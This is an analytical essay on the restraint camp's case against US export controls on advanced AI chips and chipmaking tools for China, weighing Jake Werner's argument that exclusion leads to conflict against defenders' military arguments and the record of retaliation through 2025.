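# The foreign-policy restraint case against US chip export controls on China

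## The chip controls and the writers who oppose them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Officials in Washington justify the restrictions on military grounds, because a chip that trains a commercial artificial intelligence (AI) system can also help an army design weapons. A loose group of American foreign-policy writers opposes the restrictions, more out of concern about conflict with China than about lost sales. They claim that the controls amount to economic warfare against a country with which the United States is at peace, that Beijing will retaliate, and that the exchange makes a real war between the two countries more likely.

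The strength of that case depends a good deal on whether the rules are a narrow ban on military goods or an effort to hold back a rival's industry, and the chip controls have features of both.

### The rules of October 2022

The US government had already spent about four years restricting chip sales to China one company at a time. The Commerce Department put the telecoms firms ZTE and then Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American goods. Huawei got round the listing for a while by ordering advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

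On 7 October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules for China as a whole. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, grouped the rules by the four layers of the supply chain they targeted, starting with finished chips. Sellers now needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any buyer in China, civilian or military. BIS would review applications with a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant it would refuse them. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both how much arithmetic they could do and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Data speed matters because training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for that work at the time, exceeded both limits.

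The controls also stopped American firms from freely supplying chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do calculations, the threshold was roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation, which the leading manufacturers had reached in the mid-2010s. BIS then restricted the components of the tools, such as precision lasers and mirrors that often come from a single supplier, to make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to build substitutes.

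The last layer of the controls applied to people. Any "US person" needed a licence to help a Chinese company produce advanced chips, and the term includes citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the United States, and American companies. Within days, toolmakers withdrew the staff who serviced machines in Chinese factories. Sheehan points out that many of those machines need maintenance every couple of days to keep running. The rule also cut Chinese companies off from experienced engineers, whose skill cannot be fully written down in a manual.

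American factories make only a small share of the world's advanced chips, so controls on them alone would have achieved little. BIS reached foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, which it had earlier used against Huawei. If a Chinese start-up designs an AI chip and hires a Taiwanese manufacturer to produce it, the manufacturer needs a licence from Washington to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States. The Taiwanese plant uses American machines and software, as almost every advanced plant does, so US law treats the chip as a product of American technology. In 2022 BIS did not extend the rule to foreign chipmaking tools. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers were still regulated mainly by their own governments, which both introduced controls in 2023 after American lobbying.

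Many people who don't object to American power also disliked the plan, because it might backfire. Chinese chip designers had preferred Taiwanese factories to Chinese ones, and Chinese factories had preferred foreign tools to Chinese tools, so none of the Chinese firms got the demanding customers they needed to improve. Cutting them off from foreign suppliers would force them to work with one another. Sheehan, who had given this warning himself, read the rules as a bet that the harm from banning components and foreign talent would outweigh any such gain. This objection is about whether the controls work, but most of the writers considered here would still object if the controls worked perfectly. They would perhaps object more, because a policy that crippled China's chip industry would give Beijing a larger grievance.

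They draw much of their evidence about American motives from a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out. Sullivan said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Unlike the old aim, the new one has no obvious stopping point, and a Chinese official could reasonably take it to mean that any Chinese progress in chips is a problem for Washington.

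### Changes up to December 2026

BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia had begun selling China versions of its chips with slower data links, and again in December 2024, when it added the high-speed memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for that chip with case-by-case review. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument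 of Economic Statecraft*, list the conditions: third-party testing in the United States before export, a cap on China-bound volume at half of domestic sales, and a 25 per cent tariff on each shipment.

In December 2026 that licensing policy still stands, but few chips are being shipped under it. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then Beijing had restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which BIS has now restricted. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for chips, wherever they are, if the seller knows they will go to a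 data centre that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also introduces licence requirements for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress wants to go further. Three bills are due to join the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that one of them would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures for the first time the day before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of these measures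 is law yet, and US controls have not tightened steadily. Within a single year, the White House loosened the rules on selling chips and then tightened the rules on renting them, and some of the trade that Washington permitted stalled on the Chinese side.

### The restraint camp

In American foreign-policy debate, restraint is the view that the United States should use military force and coercion less and accept limits on its dominance. Its supporters include people on the left who object to war and military spending, libertarians who object to the way wars expand government at home, and conservatives who think distant commitments do nothing for Americans.

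The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank, was founded in 2019 to bring these people together. Its early donors included foundations of George Soros, who funds many progressive causes, and Charles Koch, who funds libertarian ones. The name honours John Quincy Adams, who as secretary of state warned in 1821 against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy". The institute has made the fullest case against the chip controls, mainly through the work of the historian Jake Werner, who argues that shutting China out of advanced industries leads towards conflict.

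Defense Priorities, another Washington think tank, describes itself as favouring realism, restraint and free trade. Its support for free trade gives its writers a reason to dislike export controls, one that some of Quincy's contributors on the left probably do not share. It also focuses more than Quincy does on the military questions of which allies the United States should promise to defend and with what forces.

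Part of the theory comes from academics who belong to neither institute. Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia, for instance, studies how states behave when they expect to lose access to trade. Copeland is a realist. Realism is a family of theories that explain world politics by states seeking power or security with no authority above them to enforce agreements or protect them. Realism alone does not settle the question of chips. John Mearsheimer, probably the best-known living realist, argued in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021) that Washington had blundered by helping China to grow rich and should have tried to slow it down. Restraint is a view about what a government should do, while realism is an account of how governments behave, so a person can hold either without the other.

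Of the realist ideas, the critics rely most on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Suppose a country with no plan to attack anyone builds missile defences around its cities. Its neighbour, which counted on its own missiles to deter an invasion, sees that they may no longer get through and builds more. The first country now faces a bigger arsenal than before, and both have spent a fortune. This can happen even if neither is aggressive or foolish. The critics argue that the chip controls work in the same way. Washington denies China chips to keep its military edge, and Beijing sees a foreign power controlling the supply of something the whole Chinese economy needs.

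Robert Jervis, the political scientist who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma, took its limits seriously. Reassurance helps with a state that mainly wants to be safe, but a state bent on expansion may take it for weakness and push harder. So anyone who applies the security dilemma to China is also judging, often without saying so, what China's leaders want, and nobody outside Beijing can know this well.

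### Containment, economic warfare and strategic embargo

Critics often call the controls containment, a policy of preventing a rival from gaining power or influence, which the United States adopted against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Biden's officials saw their policy differently. In *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) draw on interviews with 33 of them and report that they accepted Communist Party rule in China as permanent and aimed at "competitive coexistence", keeping American advantages while avoiding war. Chivvis and Hsia caution that former officials may flatter themselves. Esposito and Sergi, who think export controls are necessary, also describe the core logic of US chip policy in the years before 2025 as containment.

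"Economic warfare" is the more serious charge, and it has a fairly exact meaning. In *Economic Containment* (1992), a study of Western trade controls against the Soviet bloc, the Dartmouth political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguished it from a strategic embargo. A strategic embargo denies only goods of direct military use, so one against Moscow would block missile guidance parts but allow steel pipe. Economic warfare denies trade more widely, to weaken the rival's economy as a source of power. It would block the pipe too, because a richer Soviet Union could afford a larger army.

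Military technology was hard to separate from ordinary trade in practice. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee known as CoCom, which tried to restrict the first while leaving the second alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces how the list of controls grew. When fear of Moscow rose, as it did with the Korean War and again after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials pressed for controls on the Soviet "war economy" in general. In the 1970s they also shifted their attention from products to the knowledge of how to make them, and controls spread because that knowledge was equally useful to civilian and military factories. A Pentagon-backed report of 1976 even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the theory that using them left Soviet society better prepared to exploit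 advanced technology.

Sullivan promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest, which is close to the language of a strategic embargo. The 2022 rules can reasonably be read that way, even though they covered civilian buyers. The United States had long banned chip sales for military use in China, but the Chinese army kept buying advanced AI chips through shell companies and other intermediaries. If sellers cannot tell these intermediaries from real civilian buyers, a ban on all buyers may be the only way to keep chips from the army.

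That argument applies better to the chips than to the other controls. The ban on chipmaking tools, their parts and the engineers who run them is aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips for any purpose, and Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" describes that sort of aim. The critics' label therefore fits this industry reasonably well, but it is a poor description of American trade policy towards China as a whole, because the October 2022 rules left alone the older kinds of chip used in cars and household appliances, as well as most other trade.

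## The argument that shutting China out leads to conflict

Jake Werner made his case in a September 2023 Quincy Institute brief, *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*. He treated the chip controls as one part of a wider effort to keep Chinese companies out of the most valuable parts of the world economy. President Biden had told Congress that year that he wanted competition with China, not conflict. Werner replied that much of what Biden's officials called competition was an attempt to end competition.

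### Competition and exclusion

In Werner's sense, two sides compete when they share a space, such as a market, and stay connected through the contest. The loser can compete again, which gives it a reason to accept the result. Exclusion means one side tries to stop the other from competing there at all. A tariff on Chinese cars leaves the carmaker some chance of selling them, but a rule that denies a Chinese chip designer the only factories able to make its chips stops it from competing.

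Werner doesn't think rules alone keep competition peaceful. He compares Coca-Cola and Pepsi with two Mexican drug cartels, which also compete for market share. The drinks companies obey the rules because each benefits from the system that the rules protect and knows that the other does too. The cartels have no such assurance, so each has a reason to strike first. Werner says the United States and China have twice had a shared stake of this kind. From 1971 both wanted to contain the Soviet Union, and from the 1980s both wanted world trade to grow. The second arrangement broke down after the 2008 financial crisis, as growth slowed and Chinese firms began to challenge American ones more directly.

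Werner allows that exclusion can make the excluding side safer if the other side is weak or has lost interest in the field. He sees danger when the excluded party is strong, wants to stay and regards the field as vital. He is less consistent about how certain conflict is. According to the brief's summary, exclusion from a significant field "necessarily leads to conflict", but in an essay for Time two months later he called conflict "a likely outcome". The weaker claim is easier to defend. "Conflict" is also a loose term, covering trade retaliation and diplomatic hostility as well as war. Evidence that exclusion leads to the first two doesn't show that it leads to war.

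### Why chips

Werner lists eight sets of American measures, including subsidies that Chinese firms cannot claim and a trade framework for Asia that leaves China out. He calls the chip controls perhaps the most provocative, because the limits do not rise as technology advances. A chip at the 2022 limit will look ordinary by 2030, and under fixed limits China still could not freely buy a better one. He added in Time that the Commerce Department had previously used its power to restrict exports against goods directly related to weapons, and against particular buyers. In 2022 it applied that power to a whole category of mainly commercial goods and to every company in China. The limits have proved less rigid than he feared, because in 2026 Washington began to license the H200, a chip well above them.

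Werner next argues that exclusion threatens the Communist Party itself. The Party justifies its monopoly on power by saying that it freed China from a century of foreign domination and then made the country richer. If some of the same foreign powers now join to hold back Chinese industry, they challenge both claims. Werner also argues that since 2008 Chinese growth, government revenue and family savings have rested on a property bubble. The leadership needs another source of growth before it can safely let the bubble deflate, and it has chosen high technology. He therefore sees the controls as a threat to China's way out of a financial collapse.

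Later events have weakened this premise. In late August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in Shanghai, and Werner wrote in Time that exclusion might not be achievable. By May 2026, in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, he was describing Chinese businesses as leaders in a growing number of advanced industries and warning that America could fall behind in batteries and robotics. The Chinese government therefore has plenty of progress to show its people, even if its companies cannot buy the best AI chips. Werner could answer that trying to hold a country down causes resentment even when it fails. That is probably true, but his prediction that Beijing must fight back depends on the much stronger claim that exclusion threatens the Party's survival.

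### Why the controls spread

Werner argues that every restriction leaves gaps and that closing them opens new ones. He compares this to an empire that conquers the land beyond its frontier for safety and then has a new frontier to worry about.

The record since 2022 mostly supports him. In October 2023 the Biden administration extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries there from obtaining chips, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls. The November 2026 rule on rented chips closed another gap. But in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno trace the growth of the controls to other causes too. Members of Congress gain by accusing an administration of weakness, and crises create demands for punishment. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington put six Chinese aerospace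 firms on the Entity List. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno of a daily battle to keep the list of controlled technologies short while the Pentagon and other agencies pushed to lengthen it.

Controls can also shrink. CoCom settled on a fairly narrow embargo in the 1960s, and in the calmer 1970s its members made thousands of exceptions a year. The Trump administration reportedly let H20 sales resume in 2025 in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Political relations seem to matter at least as much as the pressure to close gaps. Werner, who wants better relations, would welcome that, but it weakens his suggestion that exclusion could become self-sustaining.

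In the argument's last step before war, once officials see another country as a threat, they start to read its ordinary behaviour as part of a plot. Werner's American example is a study of how China puts pressure on Japan by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. The study included purchases of forest land in Hokkaido, with no evidence that Beijing was involved. On the Chinese side, he notes that Xi Jinping criticised the United States by name in March 2023 and that the Party publicised a meeting of its National Security Commission, both of which are unusual. People in both capitals can now build careers on the rivalry. It is hard to tell how much the chip controls contributed to this, and Werner himself dates the habit of seeing everything as a security matter to the years after 2008, before the two countries fell out.

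### From hostility to war

Werner writes that violent conflict would become dramatically more likely if each country organised its society and its partners against the other. This is the weakest step in the argument, because he does not estimate how likely conflict was to begin with or describe what would set it off. The closest he comes to an explanation is to suggest that a country with no investment in the American-led system has less to lose by attacking it.

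A year later, in *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, Werner (2024) warned more specifically of proxy wars like those of the Cold War and of an accident or miscalculation around Taiwan or in the South China Sea. The chip controls might contribute indirectly by making a collision at sea harder to settle, because each government would already assume the worst of the other. But Werner's first priority for security is to reduce military tensions in the region, which suggests that he too sees the most immediate danger there.

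The Cold War is an awkward precedent for Werner's argument. The United States and its allies denied the Soviet Union advanced technology for four decades, and the superpowers never fought each other directly. Werner has a partial answer, since the Soviet Union never had much access to Western markets to lose, whereas China grew rich in them. Nuclear weapons also gave both superpowers an overwhelming reason to avoid war, which makes the effect of technology controls hard to separate out. The Soviet case therefore shows that denying technology need not lead to war, but leaves open whether the policy is safe against a country that already depends on the trade.

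China's early response also fits the argument poorly, because it was mild for a government whose legitimacy was supposedly at stake. Werner acknowledged that by September 2023 Beijing had done little beyond restricting exports of two niche metals, shutting the American chipmaker Micron out of part of its market and obstructing a few Western companies, including Intel in its planned merger with Tower Semiconductor. He expected harsher measures to follow. The later record of retaliation is a fair test of that forecast, but it can't show whether shutting China out leads to war, because governments can restrict each other's trade for years without fighting.

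Werner's account of what causes the rivalry also weakens his argument. He mainly blames a world economy that grows slowly and shares its gains badly, so that each country thinks it can prosper only at the other's expense. If he is right, the controls are partly a symptom of the rivalry, and lifting them would leave most of the pressure toward conflict in place. He could more easily defend the modest claim that the controls worsen relations between two countries that could go to war for other reasons. Supporters of the controls can accept that this is a real harm and still think the military benefit outweighs it.

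### Containment, subordination and the small yard

Werner writes that Biden's officials wanted to keep China in "permanent subordination", trading freely in cheaper goods while the United States and its allies held on to the most advanced industries. He rejects Xi's March 2023 accusation of "comprehensive containment, encirclement, and suppression of China", saying that the officials did not want to overthrow the Chinese government and that their measures were targeted.

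Werner's evidence includes a remark by Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official who drew up the 2022 rules. Estevez did not object to China making simple airbag chips, which American carmakers buy, but said it could not have the most advanced chips. Werner's reading is reasonable, though an official who cared only about weapons might have said the same thing. Werner also doubts that a targeted policy is much safer than a general one, because the targets are the industries that both governments expect to determine future wealth and power.

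The officials denied any such aim. In April 2023, Yellen said the measures were not meant to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization", though she accepted that they might have economic effects, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen Says U.S. Isn’t Seeking a “Winner Take All”*. A week later, Jake Sullivan described "a small yard and a high fence" and promised to keep the controls focused on technologies that could tilt the military balance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023). He also denied that the controls were a "technology blockade", according to the South China Morning Post's *US seeks to ‘de-risk’ its relationship with China, national security adviser says*. In October 2024, he still said that the yard was small and that he did not want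 to expand it "needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). The administration had expanded the controls once by then, and it expanded them again two months later.

Other evidence suggests that the United States wanted to slow China down. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in 2021 that the United States needed Europe's help if it wanted to slow China's rate of innovation. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 2022 rules as part of an effort to slow China's development of advanced AI. Slowing China can still be a military aim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) presents the policy as a way to delay a possible invasion of Taiwan by holding back China's military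 modernisation. If that is the plan, Sullivan's and Werner's accounts differ less than they seem to. Beijing cannot verify the motive, so a security dilemma can start even if the officials who wrote the rules are sincere.

### Embargo or economic warfare?

A ban on a short list of goods can be either a strategic embargo, which denies goods of military use, or economic warfare, which tries to weaken the economy behind the army. In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, a study of CoCom, Førland (1991) defined economic warfare by its aim and treated an embargo on strategic goods as a tool that could serve either purpose. He preferred a broad definition of "strategic" that covers anything a country needs for its military potential but makes inefficiently at home. For China, advanced chips and the machines that make them fit that definition almost perfectly.

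The ban on sales to civilian buyers can count as a strategic embargo because the Chinese army uses shell companies. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which pushes civilian and military industry to share technology, makes it more plausible that civilian purchases would help the army. The controls on high-speed memory that Washington added in 2024 also fit an embargo, since this memory is a vital part of AI systems that an army could use. The controls on tools and engineers look more like economic warfare, as do limits that stay fixed while technology advances elsewhere.

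The military argument can be used to justify restricting far more than chips. Førland points out that in both world wars, governments that set out to block strategic goods ended up blocking almost everything, because nearly any product helps a country fight. Some members of Congress already apply this reasoning to China. Blaine Luetkemeyer, then a Republican congressman, said that trade with China helped it build up its military and that the United States had "got to stop everything going to China".

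The 2022 rules fall far short of that. Troy Perkins, a State Department official working on China, held in 1950 that economic warfare required a complete embargo, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. The chip controls would not meet his standard. "Technological containment" may be a better name for them. Lee and Maher (2022) distinguish it from economic containment in *US economic statecraft and great power competition*. Four days before the rules came out, they observed that Washington had contained particular Chinese companies without systematically separating the two economies. The rules then extended that containment from companies to an industry.

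People can accept the harsher label, "economic warfare," without accepting Werner's forecast. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) use the term in *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare* but do not call for repeal. They want officials to tie each control to a specific security reason. They also want officials to justify any expansion beyond the real chokepoints and give it an end date or a review.

Førland also argues that CoCom was not a sanction in the usual sense, because its members did not expect Soviet leaders to change their conduct in return for relief. Beijing likewise had no obvious concession it could make to get the 2022 chip rules lifted. This probably supports Werner's fears more than the name does, since a government that cannot end the pressure by complying has more reason to look for leverage of its own.

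### What Werner would do instead

Werner published his alternative, the Quincy Institute's *Common Good Diplomacy*, on the same day as his critique. He argues that the United States and China both want to preserve the existing international order and reform parts of it, so they could work together on problems that neither can solve alone. He suggests joint action on climate change, shared financing of projects in poorer countries, and talks on global reform in the G20, where China and developing countries have a larger voice than in groups of rich countries. He also criticises Beijing's aggressive behaviour around Taiwan and its use of trade to punish South Korea, Australia and Lithuania.

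He does not say which chip rules Washington should drop. His closest proposal is that the two governments write new global guidelines for economic statecraft, mainly so that every country could support its own industries. Such guidelines might one day cover export controls, but they would be little help to an official deciding whether a Chinese laboratory may buy a thousand AI chips.

The 2024 programme is more ambitious but no more specific about chips. Werner wrote it for the American left, and the Quincy Institute said it was also working on a conservative version. He calls for stronger labour rights worldwide, far more investment in poor countries and looser intellectual property rules, which would spread technology more widely. He also proposes arms control talks and a smaller American military presence near China, to buy time for the economic reforms. Those reforms would take decades,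 if they came at all, so the programme offers little guidance on chip controls in the meantime.

The May 2026 policy note is much more practical, but it concerns Chinese investment in the United States. Werner wants Washington to welcome Chinese factories in advanced industries, chiefly batteries and electric vehicles, if they share technology and create good jobs. One model is a European Commission proposal under which Chinese investments above €100 million would have to meet four of six conditions, on matters such as local ownership, research and employment. Another is Washington's response to fears of Japanese industry in the 1980s, which was partly to encourage Japanese firms to build in America. One objection is that subsidised Chinese firms could capture the market and then leave. Werner replies that the government can limit competition and hold companies to their commitments.

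Most of the note is about American competitiveness. He discusses war only near the end, suggesting that profitable ties would weaken the people on both sides who use economic resentment to win support for military moves. The plan follows from his theory, since it would give China a stake in the American economy again. But it would leave the chip controls as they are, and by his own reasoning exclusion from one vital field is enough to cause trouble. A battery plant in Michigan might soften the grievance, but it would not give a Chinese AI company the chips it wants.

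### How far the rest of the camp agrees

Other critics on the left focus less on the risk of war. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* (2026) argues that each round of controls has led Beijing to spend more on its own industry, while American chipmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research. Someone who wants the United States to stay far ahead of China could agree with both claims.

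Defense Priorities seems to have published no paper making Werner's claim that the controls lead towards war. Its work on Taiwan's chip industry deals with a different question, whether the factories there are a reason to defend the island. When the Biden administration tightened the controls in December 2024, Jennifer Kavanagh, the institute's director of military analysis, explained them to Nikkei Asia in purely military terms. In comments reproduced in Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), she said they seemed to target AI that could process battlefield information quickly or shorten the development of new weapons. She did not condemn the controls or call them economic warfare. She thought they would come too late to affect what China's army could have ready by 2027, the year by which, according to US intelligence, Xi wants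 it to be able to move against Taiwan. She thought they were more likely aimed at what the army might have in 2035.

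## Replies from defenders, and the record of retaliation

Defenders of the chip controls tend to explain them as Kavanagh did, by what the Chinese army could do with the chips. If they are right, selling the chips also carries a risk of war, and the critics have counted only the risk from restricting them.

### What the Chinese army wants with the chips

Gregory Allen made the military case for the controls in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, starting with the Pentagon's own experience. Project Maven, an early programme to bring AI into the US military, showed that the department's ordinary computers could not run modern AI, so it had to buy large numbers of specialised chips of the kind Nvidia makes. China's army began its own AI programme at about the same time, in 2017, and needed the same kind of chips, but no Chinese company made them. Researchers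 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. China's top nuclear weapons laboratory also repeatedly bought American chips.

The same Georgetown centre has since studied thousands of newer procurement documents. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that the army is asking for drone swarms, satellite-targeting software and systems that combine sensor data and advise commanders. The advisory systems may especially appeal to it because Chinese strategists worry that their officers are inexperienced. The documents also repeatedly mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains its AI models on American chips. This matters for the argument over civilian buyers because a chip sold to a start-up with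 no military customers can still help the army if the army later adopts the start-up's model. No check on the buyer would catch this.

Bresnick concedes that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips, and he describes the controls as a way of buying the Pentagon time. He also warns that AI advice to commanders, combined with faked video or audio, could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. This is probably the most direct answer to the critics' fear of war, since helping China's army adopt AI could also make a crisis more dangerous. But neither he nor Allen estimates how much American chips would change the odds of a war, and Werner doesn't estimate how much the controls change them.

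Neither Allen nor Bresnick names Werner or the Quincy Institute. Allen answers unnamed "critics" who call the policy decoupling, and says they are wrong because it covers only advanced versions of a few products. Bresnick answers people who want to sell chips to keep China dependent on American technology, which is mostly a commercial argument. Both defend the policy well, but they don't address the claim that shutting China out leads to conflict.

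### ZTE and the choice of self-sufficiency

Defenders also argue that the 2022 rules could not have provoked China into making its own chips, because it had already decided to. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive moment to April 2018, when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to selling equipment containing American chips to Iran and paid a $1.2 billion fine, then broke the terms of the settlement and made false statements about it. The cutoff took ZTE from healthy profits to the edge of bankruptcy within months, and it survived because President Trump stepped in at Xi's personal request.

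The Chinese government concluded from this that depending on foreign suppliers was a risk. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper published a list of 35 technologies in which China depended on them, seven of them in chips. Chinese companies began to hoard chips and chipmaking tools. The state's main chip fund, which had started with $21 billion in 2014, received another $35 billion in 2019, and officials steered support towards replacing foreign suppliers even where other investments would have earned more. An American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to get rid of American technology was "already an eleven" before October 2022.

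This history also helps the critics, because the ZTE ban was itself an American restriction. If a ban on one company led Chinese leaders to treat chips as a matter of national survival, that is good evidence for a security dilemma, and the defenders have only moved its start from 2022 to 2018. Defenders can reply that ZTE had broken the law, so the ban was a punishment and not a strategy. They can also point to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, which already aimed to replace imports in key industries. By CSIS's own account, self-sufficiency was one economic goal among many before the ban and an urgent security priority after it, so American pressure seems to have made an existing goal much more important.

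Ansgar Baums disputes the defenders' remaining argument, that by 2022 there was little left to provoke, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). Like Sheehan, he argues that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked, after years in which state programmes spent heavily, bred corruption and achieved little. The "fallacy" is the belief that a country can control a hard-to-replace step in a supply chain for long. Baums says Washington built a policy on this belief without testing it, while managers in the industry expect rivals to find another way to do the same thing.

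Baums quotes Werner with approval on the loopholes that every restriction leaves, but his own worry is different. He thinks the controls will make America lose its technological lead, and he does not predict war. He also concedes that China would keep replacing Western technology even if Washington lifted the controls, because the damage is done. If he is right, repeal would calm relations less than Werner might hope.

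### Realists who want China slowed down

John Mearsheimer argues for slowing China's growth regardless of what its army buys. Under his theory, offensive realism, a great power is safest when it dominates its own region, so a state strong enough to try for dominance should try. He therefore expects a richer China to push the United States out of Asia, whatever its leaders say now. His complaint that Washington helped China grow predates the chip rules and concerns the Chinese economy as a whole. A reader who accepts that complaint would probably think the controls are too small and too late.

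Stephen Walt of Harvard, a defensive realist, disputes Mearsheimer's theory. In The International Security Podcast's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), he pointed out that almost every state that tried to dominate its region has failed, usually catastrophically. Napoleonic France, Germany in two world wars and imperial Japan all frightened their neighbours into joining forces against them. The United States succeeded in its own hemisphere, but it rose slowly, an ocean away from rivals who were busy with one another. China has strong neighbours who are already arming, so Walt thinks a bid for dominance would go badly and that Beijing has good reason not to make one.

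Walt added that a state may still gamble on such a bid if it sees an opportunity now and believes that the world is out to get it, so that waiting will only leave it weaker. This is the logic of preventive war, and it is close to what the restraint writers fear. Walt's example, however, was American talk of ending Communist Party rule. He mentioned efforts to slow Chinese technology only in passing, as a sign that Washington sees China as a long-term rival, and did not object to them.

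He and the economist Dani Rodrik have proposed that each country should act alone only as far as it must to protect its own interests, and never simply to weaken the other. A ban on chips for the Chinese army would easily pass that test, but Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead probably would not. The two realists disagree mainly about how a stronger China would behave, and a handful of past cases, most from before nuclear weapons, cannot settle that question.

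### China's response before 2025

If exclusion leads to conflict, Beijing should have retaliated more strongly as the controls grew. In the first few months it did little beyond complaining in diplomatic meetings and taking the United States to the World Trade Organization. According to press reports, it put on hold a plan to spend more than a trillion yuan on its chip industry. Retaliation began in the spring of 2023 with a security review of Micron. China then required export licences for the metals gallium and germanium and obstructed Intel's merger with Tower, the other measures that Werner listed.

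CSIS says China's response was muted in the first months because its real response, the drive for self-sufficiency, had begun in 2018. Beijing was also likely still building the tools to retaliate. China passed its first general export control law in 2020, modelled largely on the American one, and began requiring licences to export particular raw materials only in 2023. In an April 2020 speech, Xi had said that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it to deter other countries from cutting off its supplies. Defenders can fairly say that he wanted this leverage before Biden took office, but his speech came two years after the ZTE ban.

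China's clearest retaliation for a chip rule came in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the Biden administration tightened the controls. Trump had not yet returned to office, so his new tariffs cannot explain the ban. The response was quick and pointed, as Werner had predicted, but it covered only a few minerals and did not threaten to stop American factories.

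### The exchange of 2025

China's much stronger move in April 2025 was a response to tariffs. On 2 April, Trump announced tariffs far higher than any in recent decades, and Beijing responded by requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers need and get mainly from China. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes these licences as retaliation straight after mentioning the chip controls, so a reader could easily think the controls prompted them. CSIS links the licences to the tariffs, and the timing supports that.

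The next round began over chips in mid-May, when the Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. China then stopped all rare-earth exports to every country. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software and of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military use. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. By then both governments were using export controls mainly to gain leverage over each other. In June they agreed that China would license rare-earth exports again, and that Washington would lift its new restrictions and allow sales of Nvidia's H20.

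The peace lasted about three months, until the United States extended its export restrictions in late September to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. The rule reached well beyond the chip industry. Two weeks later China announced comprehensive rare-earth controls. It claimed authority over goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American tools. At the end of October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its new rules for a year.

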